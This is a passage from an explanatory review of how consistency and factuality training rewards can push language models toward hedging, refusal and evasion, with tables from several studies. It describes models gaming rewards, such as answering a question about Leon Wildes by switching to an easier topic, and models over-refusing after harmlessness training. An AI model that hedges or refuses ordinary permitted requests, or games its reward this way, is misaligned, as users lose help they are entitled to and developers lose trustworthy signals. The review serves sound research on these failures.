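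For Sentiment Consistency, a judge reads both responses together and looks for uneven framing. Its rubric lists 38 techniques, such as putting scare quotes around one side's terms or demanding more evidence from one side. The judge rates the pair as showing no, slight or frequent bias.

For Helpfulness Consistency, a judge reads each response separately and rates it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Refusals, moralising and substantial hedging lower the rating, but one brief caveat doesn't. Despite its name, the score averages helpfulness rather than comparing the two responses, so it measures what the first section called substance.

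The table shows how the rubrics would score four kinds of response pair, if the middle rating earns half credit.

| Pair of responses | Sentiment | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers to both, framed evenly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full answer to one, refusal of the other | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Equally heavy hedging on both | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Refusal of both | 100% | 0% | 50% |

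Sentiment Consistency can't distinguish the first row from the last two, and Helpfulness Consistency can't distinguish a one-sided refusal from equal hedging. The average of the two, which Phan and colleagues use to rank models, can also mislead on its own. A model that hedged equally on everything would score 75%, higher than every commercial model they tested, and one that refused everything would score 50%, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 51.8%.

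### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-14B using GRPO and about 1,000 prompts. They used a language model to select from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues about 500 topics with a clear left–right divide. Half of the prompts were neutral, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi", and responses to them earned a sentiment reward. The other half asked how good or bad one side's position, policy or politician was, and responses to them earned a helpfulness reward.

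The sentiment reward uses two anchor responses for each topic, both written in advance by Gemini 3.1 Pro. For one, the model is instructed to act as a secret left-wing activist who appears neutral, and for the other, as a right-wing one. Gemini 3.1 Pro also serves as the judge, scoring the trained model's response from 1 (as slanted as the left anchor) to 5 (as slanted as the right anchor), where 3 means balanced.

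Phan and colleagues audited four candidate anchor writers and found that 97.6% of Gemini's pairs were different enough to use, compared with only 44.6% of GPT-5.5's.

The training therefore uses a fixed reference, as BCT does, and never compares two of the model's own responses. This reference protects less against empty answers than BCT's does, because it only marks the two ends of a scale, and a response with no content can fall exactly in the middle.

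Phan and colleagues anticipated this and had the sentiment judge give a second score for helpfulness. The full reward for a response y is

- on helpfulness prompts: r_help(h)
- on sentiment prompts: r_bias(b) × r_aux(a)

where h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 5, b is the slant from 1 to 5 and a is the extra helpfulness score from 0 to 2. A response gets a = 0 if it is broken or only lists facts, a = 1 if it has some substance but ends with an empty conclusion such as "the debate continues", and a = 2 if it reaches a real judgement. The bias term is 4 for a balanced response, 2 for a moderate slant and 1 for a strong one. The extra term is 0, 1 or 3. Multiplying them gives the following rewards.

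| Slant | Facts only (a = 0) | Fence-sitting (a = 1) | Real judgement (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Moderate | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strong | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Fence-sitting earns a reward of 4, which is a third of the best reward and less than a substantive answer with a moderate slant gets. A substantive answer with a strong slant gets only 3. In a GRPO group of four fence-sitting responses and four strongly slanted ones, the average reward would be 3.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so each fence-sitting response would have an advantage of +1 and each slanted one −1. The extra term makes hedging a poor final policy, but training can still move toward hedging on topics where the model never produces anything better.

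On helpfulness prompts, scores of 0 to 5 receive rewards of −4, −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 2, respectively. An explicit refusal scores 1, which gives it a reward of −2. A positive reward requires specific evidence, such as dates, statistics or court cases. The top score also requires a measured tone and some awareness of strong opposing arguments.

Whether a response is a shortcut or the intended behaviour can depend on the standard the developer trains for. A factual account of Nancy Pelosi that offered no verdict would earn nothing under the rubric, but Anthropic wants Claude to lean toward balanced information and to withhold unsolicited opinions.

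### Results

GPT-5.5, which was not used in the training, judged the trained model and several commercial ones. The last three columns come from Anthropic's test. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Sentiment | Helpfulness | Even-handedness | Refusals | Opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9 | 51.6 | 82 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 | 98 | 0 | 43 |
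| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 | 1 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 | 8 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 | 90 | 3 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 | 82 | 7 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 | 10 | 30 |

Balance rose by about 41 points while helpfulness rose by 43 and refusals disappeared, so this isn't a shortcut by the test in the first section. The share of responses that mention opposing views went up slightly, probably because the top helpfulness score requires some awareness of them. Phan and colleagues treat that share as a matter of style, and it doesn't measure how much of each response the opposing views take up.

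Both changes were in the same direction with three other judges, though the gain in Sentiment Consistency was only 25 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro. All the judges are models using the same list of techniques, so the better evidence is the rise in even-handedness on Anthropic's test, which uses quite different prompt templates.

Phan and colleagues also had the model choose between pairs of policy proposals and told it to reply only "A" or "B". Hedging isn't possible in that format, yet the model's preferences still moved toward the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on an axis where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. This makes it less likely that the training changed only the model's tone.

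The larger gap is that Phan and colleagues report no test of factual accuracy. The helpfulness judges favor named statistics and events but aren't instructed to check whether these are true, so a model that learned to invent convincing evidence could also have reached 95%.

### Whether a balance reward alone leads to hedging

Phan and colleagues claim that Sentiment Consistency training "on its own pushes the model toward uniform caution", with hedging, refusal and both-sides framing. No run with the sentiment reward alone, with or without the extra helpfulness term, appears in the text or tables of the paper or its appendices. Phan and colleagues cite a chart that plots models on the two scores as empirical support for combining the scores. The claim therefore rests on argument and on differences between models, not on a training experiment.

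The argument is plausible. Suppose a model starts out giving slanted but substantive answers 60% of the time, balanced hedges 30% of the time and balanced, substantive answers 10% of the time. With only the bias term, both kinds of balanced response earn 4. Under the formula for the optimal policy given earlier, responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio. As training removes the slanted answers, the model therefore comes to hedge 75% of the time, even though hedges never earned more than balanced, substantive answers. With the extra term, hedges still earn 4 but balanced, substantive answers earn 12, so hedges lose share to them.

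That outcome depends on the model's starting mix of answers, which Phan and colleagues don't report. If the same model had started with 30% balanced, substantive answers and 10% hedges, the bias term alone would have led it to give substantive answers 75% of the time.

Phan and colleagues come closest to running an experiment in the paper when they change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The public system prompt that Claude Opus 4.7 receives on its website includes guidance on even-handedness. They added that guidance to their test requests and compared the results with the model's ordinary responses.

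| Claude Opus 4.7 | Sentiment | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the guidance | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| With the guidance | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

Balance rose by 11.5 points and helpfulness fell by 11.9, mostly because fully helpful responses became partially helpful. The claim predicts this trade-off, but here it follows from the guidance, which instructs the model to end persuasive content with opposing perspectives. The helpfulness judge penalises these if they are long. The guidance also discourages the model from refusing to argue for a position unless it is very extreme. The result shows that instructions to add the other side's view can raise balance and lower helpfulness, but not that a model would learn to hedge without them if it were rewarded only for balance.

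Comparisons between models give weaker support. Claude 3 Opus fits the claim, with the highest Sentiment Consistency of any commercial model tested (48.6%) and the lowest Helpfulness Consistency (24.4%). But across the 23 models that Phan and colleagues tested from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the correlation between the two scores is only 0.02. Without Claude 3 Opus it is 0.39, so among the other models, the more helpful ones tended to be more balanced. GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5 on both measures.

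The results for individual templates also fit the claim poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.6% on helpfulness when the request began "Argue that" and only 38.9% when it began "Tell me how", but its Sentiment Consistency was almost the same, at 43.0% and 44.8%. Grok 4.1 Fast was more helpful on "Argue that" requests than on "Tell me how" requests, and also far more balanced, with Sentiment Consistency of 71.0% compared with 18.0%. Hedging in current models seems to add little balance, perhaps because they hedge more for one side than for the other.

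This doesn't refute the claim, because none of these companies is known to have trained on this score. Reinforcement learning could make a model hedge uniformly, which would score well. Testing this would only take another run on the same 500 sentiment prompts without the extra term, with the results scored by the helpfulness judge.

### When a refusal counts as neutral

A balance score can also hide refusals by counting them as moderate answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) measured how much difference this makes in six widely used AI systems. In 7,500 scripted conversations, a user revealed a randomly assigned view on a topic, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models judged whether each reply took a position and, if it did, rated that position from 0 to 10. For abortion, the scale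 ran from illegal in all cases (0) to legal in all cases (10).

Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if it describes both sides without endorsing either, so his refusal rates are far higher than those on Anthropic's test. He also asks for the model's own view, while most of Anthropic's prompts ask for help with a task. A model can decline to give its own view and still agree to write an essay for either side.

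He divided users into five groups, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and calculated how far a system's answers moved toward the user's side with each step from one group to the next. The table gives this slope for abortion, first with refusals treated as missing and then with refusals scored at 5.

| System | Refusals | Slope, refusals missing | Slope, refusals at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
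| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The sixth system, Gemma 4, refused every time. When DeepSeek answered, it followed its users' views more closely than any other system, with average positions ranging from 0.1 for strong conservatives to 8.2 for strong liberals. Scoring refusals at 5 makes DeepSeek look more even-handed than GPT-5.5. If refusals were spread evenly across users, DeepSeek's slope with refusals included would be its slope for answers alone multiplied by the share of questions it answered, or 1.53 × 0.24 = 0.37, close to the 0.36 that Timoneda found.

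Scoring every refusal as a 5, the midpoint, also hides differences in which users get an answer. Claude took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users but in only 3% of its replies to everyone else. The same scoring can hide changes between model versions. On abortion, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72 when refusals count as 5. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's were between 3.9 and 4.7.

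Treating refusals as missing leaves few answers, and those may not be typical. Claude's slope, for example, is based on 65 answers. Timoneda also calculated the slopes under the worst possible assumptions about how the systems would have answered if they hadn't refused, and on abortion only GPT-5.5's stayed above zero. Any report of the slope therefore has to include the refusal rate for each group of users, however the scorer treats refusals.

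Scoring refusals at the midpoint has the opposite effect on questions with a well-supported answer. Gemma gave nearly everyone the scientific consensus on climate change, but declined to take a position in about half of its replies to sceptics. Treating those refusals as missing gives a slope of 0.20. Scoring them at 5 raises the slope to 0.69, because it treats them as if Gemma had told sceptics that the evidence was evenly divided.

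A refusal may not read as neutral. In a pilot study with an earlier GPT model, the two judges excluded 555 answers on abortion, either as refusals or because the judges disagreed about how to classify them. Timoneda had scored these answers by hand, placing 347 at a neutral 5 and the other 208 at 6 or 7, slightly toward legal abortion.

His audit covers finished products, so it can't show whether training for balance caused any of these refusals. All six systems adapted to users' tastes on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so he concludes that their political restraint is a policy rather than an inability to take sides.

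Phan and colleagues made the same scoring choice in their policy comparisons. When Claude Opus 4.7 refused to choose between two policies, they recorded an even split. They left out Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused so many of the close comparisons. Under the even-split rule, a model that refused every comparison would appear indifferent between all policies. The rule affects one chart when used for measurement, but in a training reward it would reward the model for refusing. DeepSeek's slope on abortion fell by three quarters under the midpoint rule, although its answers did not change.

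## Hedging and refusal as shortcuts in preference training

Preference-trained models gave evasive answers years before anyone rewarded them for political balance. The best-documented cases come from training that penalised harmful or false answers. Under these rewards, as under consistency objectives, a response with no content can't break the rule. But these rewards don't compare a model's answers with each other, so the cases are evidence only by analogy. Experiments that built preference data from consistency itself give direct evidence, though they mostly measured accuracy rather than hedging.

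### Evasive answers after harmlessness training

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant on two kinds of human judgement. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. Those seeking help with a task chose the more helpful reply, while those trying to provoke bad behaviour chose the more harmful one, which training treated as the worse reply. The researchers trained a reward model on both sets of choices.

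Early versions of Bai and colleagues' assistant gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. They thought a model could probably get a very good harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that". To do this, a model only has to recognise harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The reward model's scores fit this explanation, since the trained assistant's harmlessness score was near the top of the range in the crowdworkers' data, while its helpfulness score was well inside the range.

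The data collection made this worse. Because crowdworkers in the harmlessness task always picked the more harmful reply, the model learned what to avoid but little about how to handle a harmful request well, for instance by explaining the problem and trying to talk the user out of it. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), by an overlapping team, traced the evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The team's method replaced human judgements of harm with a model's. The model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies according to a short list of written principles, and the team fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. A model then chose the less harmful of two replies according to one of the principles. The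 team trained a reward model for reinforcement learning on 182,831 of these choices and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness.

The team describes the resulting assistant as "virtually never evasive" and illustrates this with sample replies. Too much training, however, made the assistant add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

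The paper also measures harm in two ways. In the first, the team told crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under that instruction, the harmlessness rating of an assistant trained on the older human data fell late in training. The team suspects this happened because the assistant was becoming more evasive. But a separate model that scored only the harmfulness of each conversation, from 0 to 4, rated the same kind of assistant as less and less harmful. The team warns that these absolute scores may be poorly calibrated, but even a well-calibrated score for harm alone would not penalize evasion.

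### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p > c/(1 + c).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The choice of c therefore determines how often a model should abstain. A developer might want c = 9 for a medical assistant, while c = 0 would suit a quiz with no penalty for guessing.

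Training that rewards correct answers usually scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that such training nearly eliminated abstention. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that the same incentive may explain why models facing hard science problems guess an answer and then check it instead of giving up, but it doesn't claim to have shown this.

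A reward that only penalises contradictions has the opposite effect. Abstaining never scores lower than answering, and the two tie only if the model never contradicts itself. Because this reward doesn't depend on accuracy, even a model that is right 99% of the time does better by abstaining if its rare errors cause contradictions.

Adding a reward for correctness restores a threshold. Take a yes/no question in two wordings, with an error probability of 1 − p on each wording, independently. The two answers contradict each other with probability 2p(1 − p). If correctness earns p on average and a contradiction costs λ, answering both wordings earns

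p − 2λp(1 − p)

For λ above one half, this is positive only if p > 1 − 1/(2λ). The threshold is 50% at λ = 1 and 90% at λ = 5, the same as for wrong-answer penalties of 1 and 9. A contradiction penalty works like a penalty of 2λ − 1 for wrong answers, but only when errors are independent. If the model makes the same error on both wordings, it receives no penalty.

### Factuality pairs built from the model's own agreement

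Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built preference pairs from consistency in order to reduce false statements in short biographies and medical answers. Their method, which needs no outside source of facts, has five steps:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt such as "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft."
2. Use GPT-3.5 to split each response into separate claims and turn each claim into a question.
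3. Have the small open model Llama-1-7B answer each question 20 times, and group the answers that match.
4. Score the claim by the share of answers in the largest group, and the response by the average over its claims.
5. For each pair of responses, prefer the one with the higher score, and train on these pairs with DPO.

The score in step 4 measures how much the 20 answers agree with each other, whether or not they match the claim. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and 19 of the 20 answers are "cello", the claim scores 0.95. The method relies on the model rarely making false claims on points where its answers agree.

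Averaging over claims also rewards leaving out uncertain ones. A response with eight claims that score 0.9 and two that score 0.4 averages 0.8, and deleting the two weak claims raises the average to 0.9. A response with only one safe claim could score 1. Vagueness also raises the score, since a model's answers are usually more consistent about the century of someone's birth than about the year.

Tian and colleagues also trained models on pairs that they scored against Wikipedia, keeping the rest of the method the same, so rewarding agreement can be compared directly with rewarding support from an outside source. The table gives the average number of correct and wrong claims per response. The Llama-1 and Llama-2 starting models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the sampled responses, and Llama-2-Chat is the standard assistant version.

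| Model | Pairs scored by | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | (Before) | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| | Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| | Agreement | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2 | (Before) | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| | Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| | Agreement | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
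| Llama-2-Chat | (Before) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| | Wikipedia | 19.9 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| | Agreement | 20.9 | 4.8 | 10.3 | 5.7 |

Training on agreement pairs removed most of the false claims from Llama-1's biographies, but it also cut the total number of claims by about half and the number of correct ones by almost a quarter. Wikipedia pairs removed nearly as many false claims and slightly increased the number of correct ones. On Llama-2, both kinds of pair left about two false claims per biography, but agreement pairs left almost six fewer correct ones. That gap roughly measures what the model lost when agreement replaced an outside check. The gap may be somewhat too large, because Tian and colleagues evaluated the models with the same kind of Wikipedia check they used to build the Wikipedia pairs.

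A training signal that rewards omission doesn't always produce it, at least in a single round of DPO. After training on agreement pairs, Llama-2-Chat made about as many claims as before, and more of them were correct. Llama-1's medical responses contained more correct claims but also more wrong ones.

Tian and colleagues did not measure abstention or vagueness in their main results. Their trained models wrote more direct and less conversational sentences, which is slight evidence against vagueness. However, a claim count treats "born in 1955" and "born in the twentieth century" as equal. According to *FLAME* (2024), this kind of factuality tuning makes models more factual but worse at following instructions. *FLAME* attributes the conflict to instruction-following preference data, which encourages long, detailed answers, while factuality data discourages false claims.

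### Self-Consistency Preference Optimization

Pairs built from votes gave better results on mathematics. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, sampled eight solutions to each problem, then preferred one with the most common final answer over one with the least common. They trained on these pairs with a form of DPO, then repeated the process once with the improved model. They also had a model write extra problems, and discarded those on which its answers didn't agree enough.

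The table gives percent accuracy for 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains competition problems and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Test | Before | One round | Two rounds | Two rounds with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.2 | 61.0 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| MATH | 14.5 | 17.4 | 19.7 | 20.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 11.6 | 17.0 | 18.1 | (not tested) |

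Consistency, measured by the share of votes for the leading answer, rose in each round, and accuracy rose with it. Prasad and colleagues' main results don't cover response length or abstention. But they calculated accuracy over all test questions, so the models couldn't have raised it by abstaining.

It may have helped that Prasad and colleagues used a mathematics problem only if at least half of the responses agreed, and that they weighted each pair by the difference in vote share. With eight responses, a pair gets a weight of 0.75 if the preferred answer has seven votes and the rejected answer has one, but 0.375 if they have four and one. GRPO with a majority-vote reward does the reverse, reinforcing each matching response most strongly when the majority is weakest. Without the weights, accuracy on GSM8K after one round was 58.5% instead of 61.0%.

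The agreement threshold also involves a trade-off. On MATH, raising it from 10% to 50% of the votes cut the training data from 6,700 pairs to 1,800 but improved accuracy from 15.4% to 17.4%. At 70%, only about 700 pairs remained, and accuracy fell to 14.8%.

The gains were also leveling off. On GSM8K, the accuracy of an eight-sample vote rose from 51.8% to 71.5% in the first round, then slipped to 71.1%. As the models became more consistent, Prasad and colleagues had to raise the sampling temperature, making responses more random, to find a losing answer. They report that a third round added little. With so few rounds, the experiment can't rule out a late collapse like the one in long majority-vote runs.

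Factual questions can give a model more opportunity to answer "I don't know" than numerical problems do. Wei and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any training and took majority votes. With more votes, the model was right more often but also abstained more often. Wrong guesses tend to differ from one another, while every "I don't know" counts as the same answer. If a model abstains 30% of the time, answers correctly 20% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong answers, "I don't know" usually wins. Preference pairs built from such votes would teach the model to abstain every time. Requiring the winning answer to have half the votes would usually exclude that question, but not one on which the model already abstains 60% of the time.

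Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak training with DPO, which they call a variant of BCT, produced the clearest measured rise in refusals among experiments with consistency-based pairs. But the preferred response was always a refusal, so the model learned to refuse directly from the training pairs, not as a shortcut to consistency.

Consistency pairs don't have to compare answers. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) ranks five explanations of a model's decision by how closely the parts of the input that influenced each explanation match the parts that influenced the decision. It then uses DPO to train on the best and worst explanations. The ranking doesn't depend on whether the decision was right, so a wrong decision with a well-matched explanation still gives a good pair.

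### Factual answers to a different question

Rewards for factual accuracy are a harder test for the shortcut argument, because they check claims against outside evidence. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. If T is the number of claims and F is the number with support, the full reward for a well-formed answer is

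F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. Chen and colleagues point out that without the relevance term, a model could get a very high score by answering every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

In an early experiment, their model came close to this. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could provide information on immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Hedging let the model switch to a topic on which it could earn more reward.

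The table shows average results on six sets of factual questions. The last column is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
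| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues write that a reward for factuality alone taught the model to give much shorter and less detailed answers. In this comparison, however, rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims and reduced the total number of claims by only about 12%. GPT-4o preferred the answers less often, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the facts being less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for detail increased both precision and detail but lowered the preference rate further, because the model added true general statements that had little to do with the question.

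The precision term may explain why answers didn't shrink. It divides by T + 1 instead of T, so an answer with one supported claim and no errors scores only 0.5, while an answer with ten such claims scores 0.91. This penalises one-sentence answers, which the plain average in Tian and colleagues' method does not.

When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten sampled responses, its answers got shorter. Supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer, while precision rose to 55.9%. They note that more factual responses are often shorter because they leave out false statements, so DPO can train the model to write shorter answers. To prevent this, they used pairs of nearly equal length. After DPO, the model gave 25.7 supported claims per answer with a precision of 67.8%, but its answers were less relevant, and GPT-4o preferred them only 37.8% of the time.

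Automatic checkers and model judges produced all of these figures, with no human validation. The figures still show that a factuality reward can make a model less useful even while it writes more true statements, so researchers can't detect every shortcut by counting words or refusals. A consistency reward checks less than Chen and colleagues' reward, because it doesn't require support from outside the model.

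### Rewards that allow "I don't know"

Wei and colleagues used GRPO to train models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the c = 1 case from the table of penalties. They compared the result with a version that also gave −1 for abstaining.

Suppose one of eight responses in a GRPO group is right, five are wrong and two abstain. The average reward is −0.5, so the right answer gets an advantage of +2.12, each abstention +0.71 and each wrong answer −0.71. If five are right, one is wrong and two abstain, each right answer gets +0.71, each abstention −0.71 and the wrong answer −2.12. So training encourages abstention on a question only when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold.

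The comparison also included R-Tuning, an earlier supervised method. For this baseline, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and changed the target answer to "I don't know" if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting data. The table gives average percentages on four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without retrieving documents. Responses that were neither right nor wrong were abstentions.

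| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| | GRPO, −1 for abstaining | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | GRPO, 0 for abstaining | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| | R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| | GRPO, −1 for abstaining | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | GRPO, 0 for abstaining | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

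Changing the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 raised the abstention rate from almost zero to at least half. On Llama, the version that allowed abstention gave almost as many right answers as the untrained model and less than half as many wrong ones.

Wei and colleagues' main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 0. Without retrieval, the untrained models and every method in the comparison except GRPO with a reward of 0 for abstaining had negative averages, which is worse than never answering. That version of GRPO averaged 5.7 on Qwen and 10.5 on Llama.

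The margin disappears on hard questions. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts, Qwen abstained 91% of the time after this training. Its right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6% and its wrong ones from 76.7% to 5.3%, for a score of −1.7, slightly lower than if it had always abstained. The abstentions still mostly reflect reasonable caution, since before the training the model gave about ten wrong answers for every right one.

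Abstention and accuracy can also rise together. When Llama could use retrieved documents on CRAG, another of the four question sets, training raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut its wrong ones from 43.5% to 19.4%. The model had learned both to use the documents better and to decline when they didn't help.

### Telling caution from evasion

Defenders of these rewards can argue that much of the new hedging is honest. A model that used to guess and now admits it doesn't know has improved, even if its accuracy over all questions falls a little. Wei and colleagues make this argument for their own method, saying the model abstains because it recognises the limits of its knowledge. The abstention rate alone can't show whether hedging is honest. On Llama, R-Tuning and GRPO with a reward of 0 for abstaining had similar abstention rates, 46.6% and 48.5%, but the GRPO version gave 11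 percentage points more right answers.

A better measure is the share of right answers among those the model stopped giving. This share equals the model's earlier accuracy on the questions it attempted if it withdraws answers at random, and is much lower if it mainly withdraws answers it doesn't know. The published averages allow a rough estimate of the share, based on the net loss of right and wrong answers, or of right and wrong claims in the biographies.

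| Training | Right among all answers before | Right among answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement pairs, Llama-1 biographies | 53% | 26% |
| Agreement pairs, Llama-2 biographies | 70% | 22% |
| R-Tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 20% |
| R-Tuning, Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 38% |
| GRPO, 0 for abstaining, Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 8% |
| GRPO, 0 for abstaining, Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 3% |

By this estimate, R-Tuning on Llama did no better than withdrawing answers at random, which supports Wei and colleagues' description of it as overly conservative. Training on the agreement pairs was clearly selective, so it did not raise the score just by shortening the biographies. GRPO with a reward of 0 for abstaining was even more selective. These estimates are approximate because a model may also learn new correct answers during training, which would hide some of the ones it withdrew.

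Whether the withdrawals were worthwhile depends on c, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one. Abstaining from a group of answers is worthwhile if the share of right ones is below c/(1 + c). At c = 1, the threshold is 50%, and every row in the table is below it. At c = 0.2, the threshold is about 17%, and only the two GRPO rows are below it. The same behaviour can therefore be sensible in a medical product but needlessly evasive in a brainstorming tool.

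A more precise test is to make the model answer the questions it declined. If its accuracy on them exceeds the threshold for the chosen c, it abstained too often. For answers that hedge instead of declining, the calibration check that Pres and colleagues describe tests whether the model hedges too much by comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right. Long answers also need a relevance check, since the reply about Leon Wildes would pass a test of its facts.

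Consistency rewards are best tested on questions where a model's agreement across samples is a poor guide to its accuracy. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 12 of 20 samples, with scattered errors in the rest, and gives the same wrong answer to another question in all 20. At c = 1, it should answer the first and abstain on the second. A reward for agreement alone favours the reverse, because abstaining removes the disagreement on the first question, while the answers to the second already agree. A developer could use a small set of questions with known answers to track abstention on both types during training. If abstention rises mainly on questions that the model usually gets right but answers inconsistently, the reward is producing hedging rather than calibration.

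## What a model inherits from the reference it is trained to match

A model trained to match a fixed set of varied, substantive responses can't succeed by giving one empty answer to everything, but it also learns the flaws in those responses. If BCT worked perfectly, the model's accuracy on cued prompts would equal its accuracy on clean prompts before training. Accuracy would rise on prompts where the cue had misled the model, but fall where a correct cue had steered it away from its own wrong answer.

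When a model's clean answer (the one it gives without a suggestion) is wrong and the suggested answer is correct, BCT teaches the model to reject the suggestion and repeat its mistake. Such cases can be common. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) applied four consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, to two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training set had 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each with a suggested answer, which was correct on 239 of them. Gemma's saved clean answer was wrong on 144 of those 239 questions, and Llama's on 114.

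Training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues compared the two on questions that the models got wrong without help. Before training, the models adopted both correct and wrong suggestions more than half the time. Training cut both rates sharply. Across the four methods, the cut for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the cut for wrong ones. The experiments that introduced these methods tested only wrong suggestions, so they couldn't detect the drop for correct ones.

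Correcting the reference helped little. Gupta and colleagues tested a variant of BCT in which every target was correct. They kept the saved answer where it was right, replaced it with the correct answer where the suggestion was right, and dropped the other questions. On Gemma, this variant still reduced how often the model followed correct suggestions by 1.06 times as much as it reduced how often the model followed wrong ones. The ratio for ordinary BCT was 1.26, and both reductions were larger. The wording of a suggestion doesn't show whether it is right, so a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for trusting some suggestions more than others.

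### Starting from models that already misbehave

Africa and Mani, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the model that supplies the reference already has a serious fault. They fine-tuned open models to show one of four failures:

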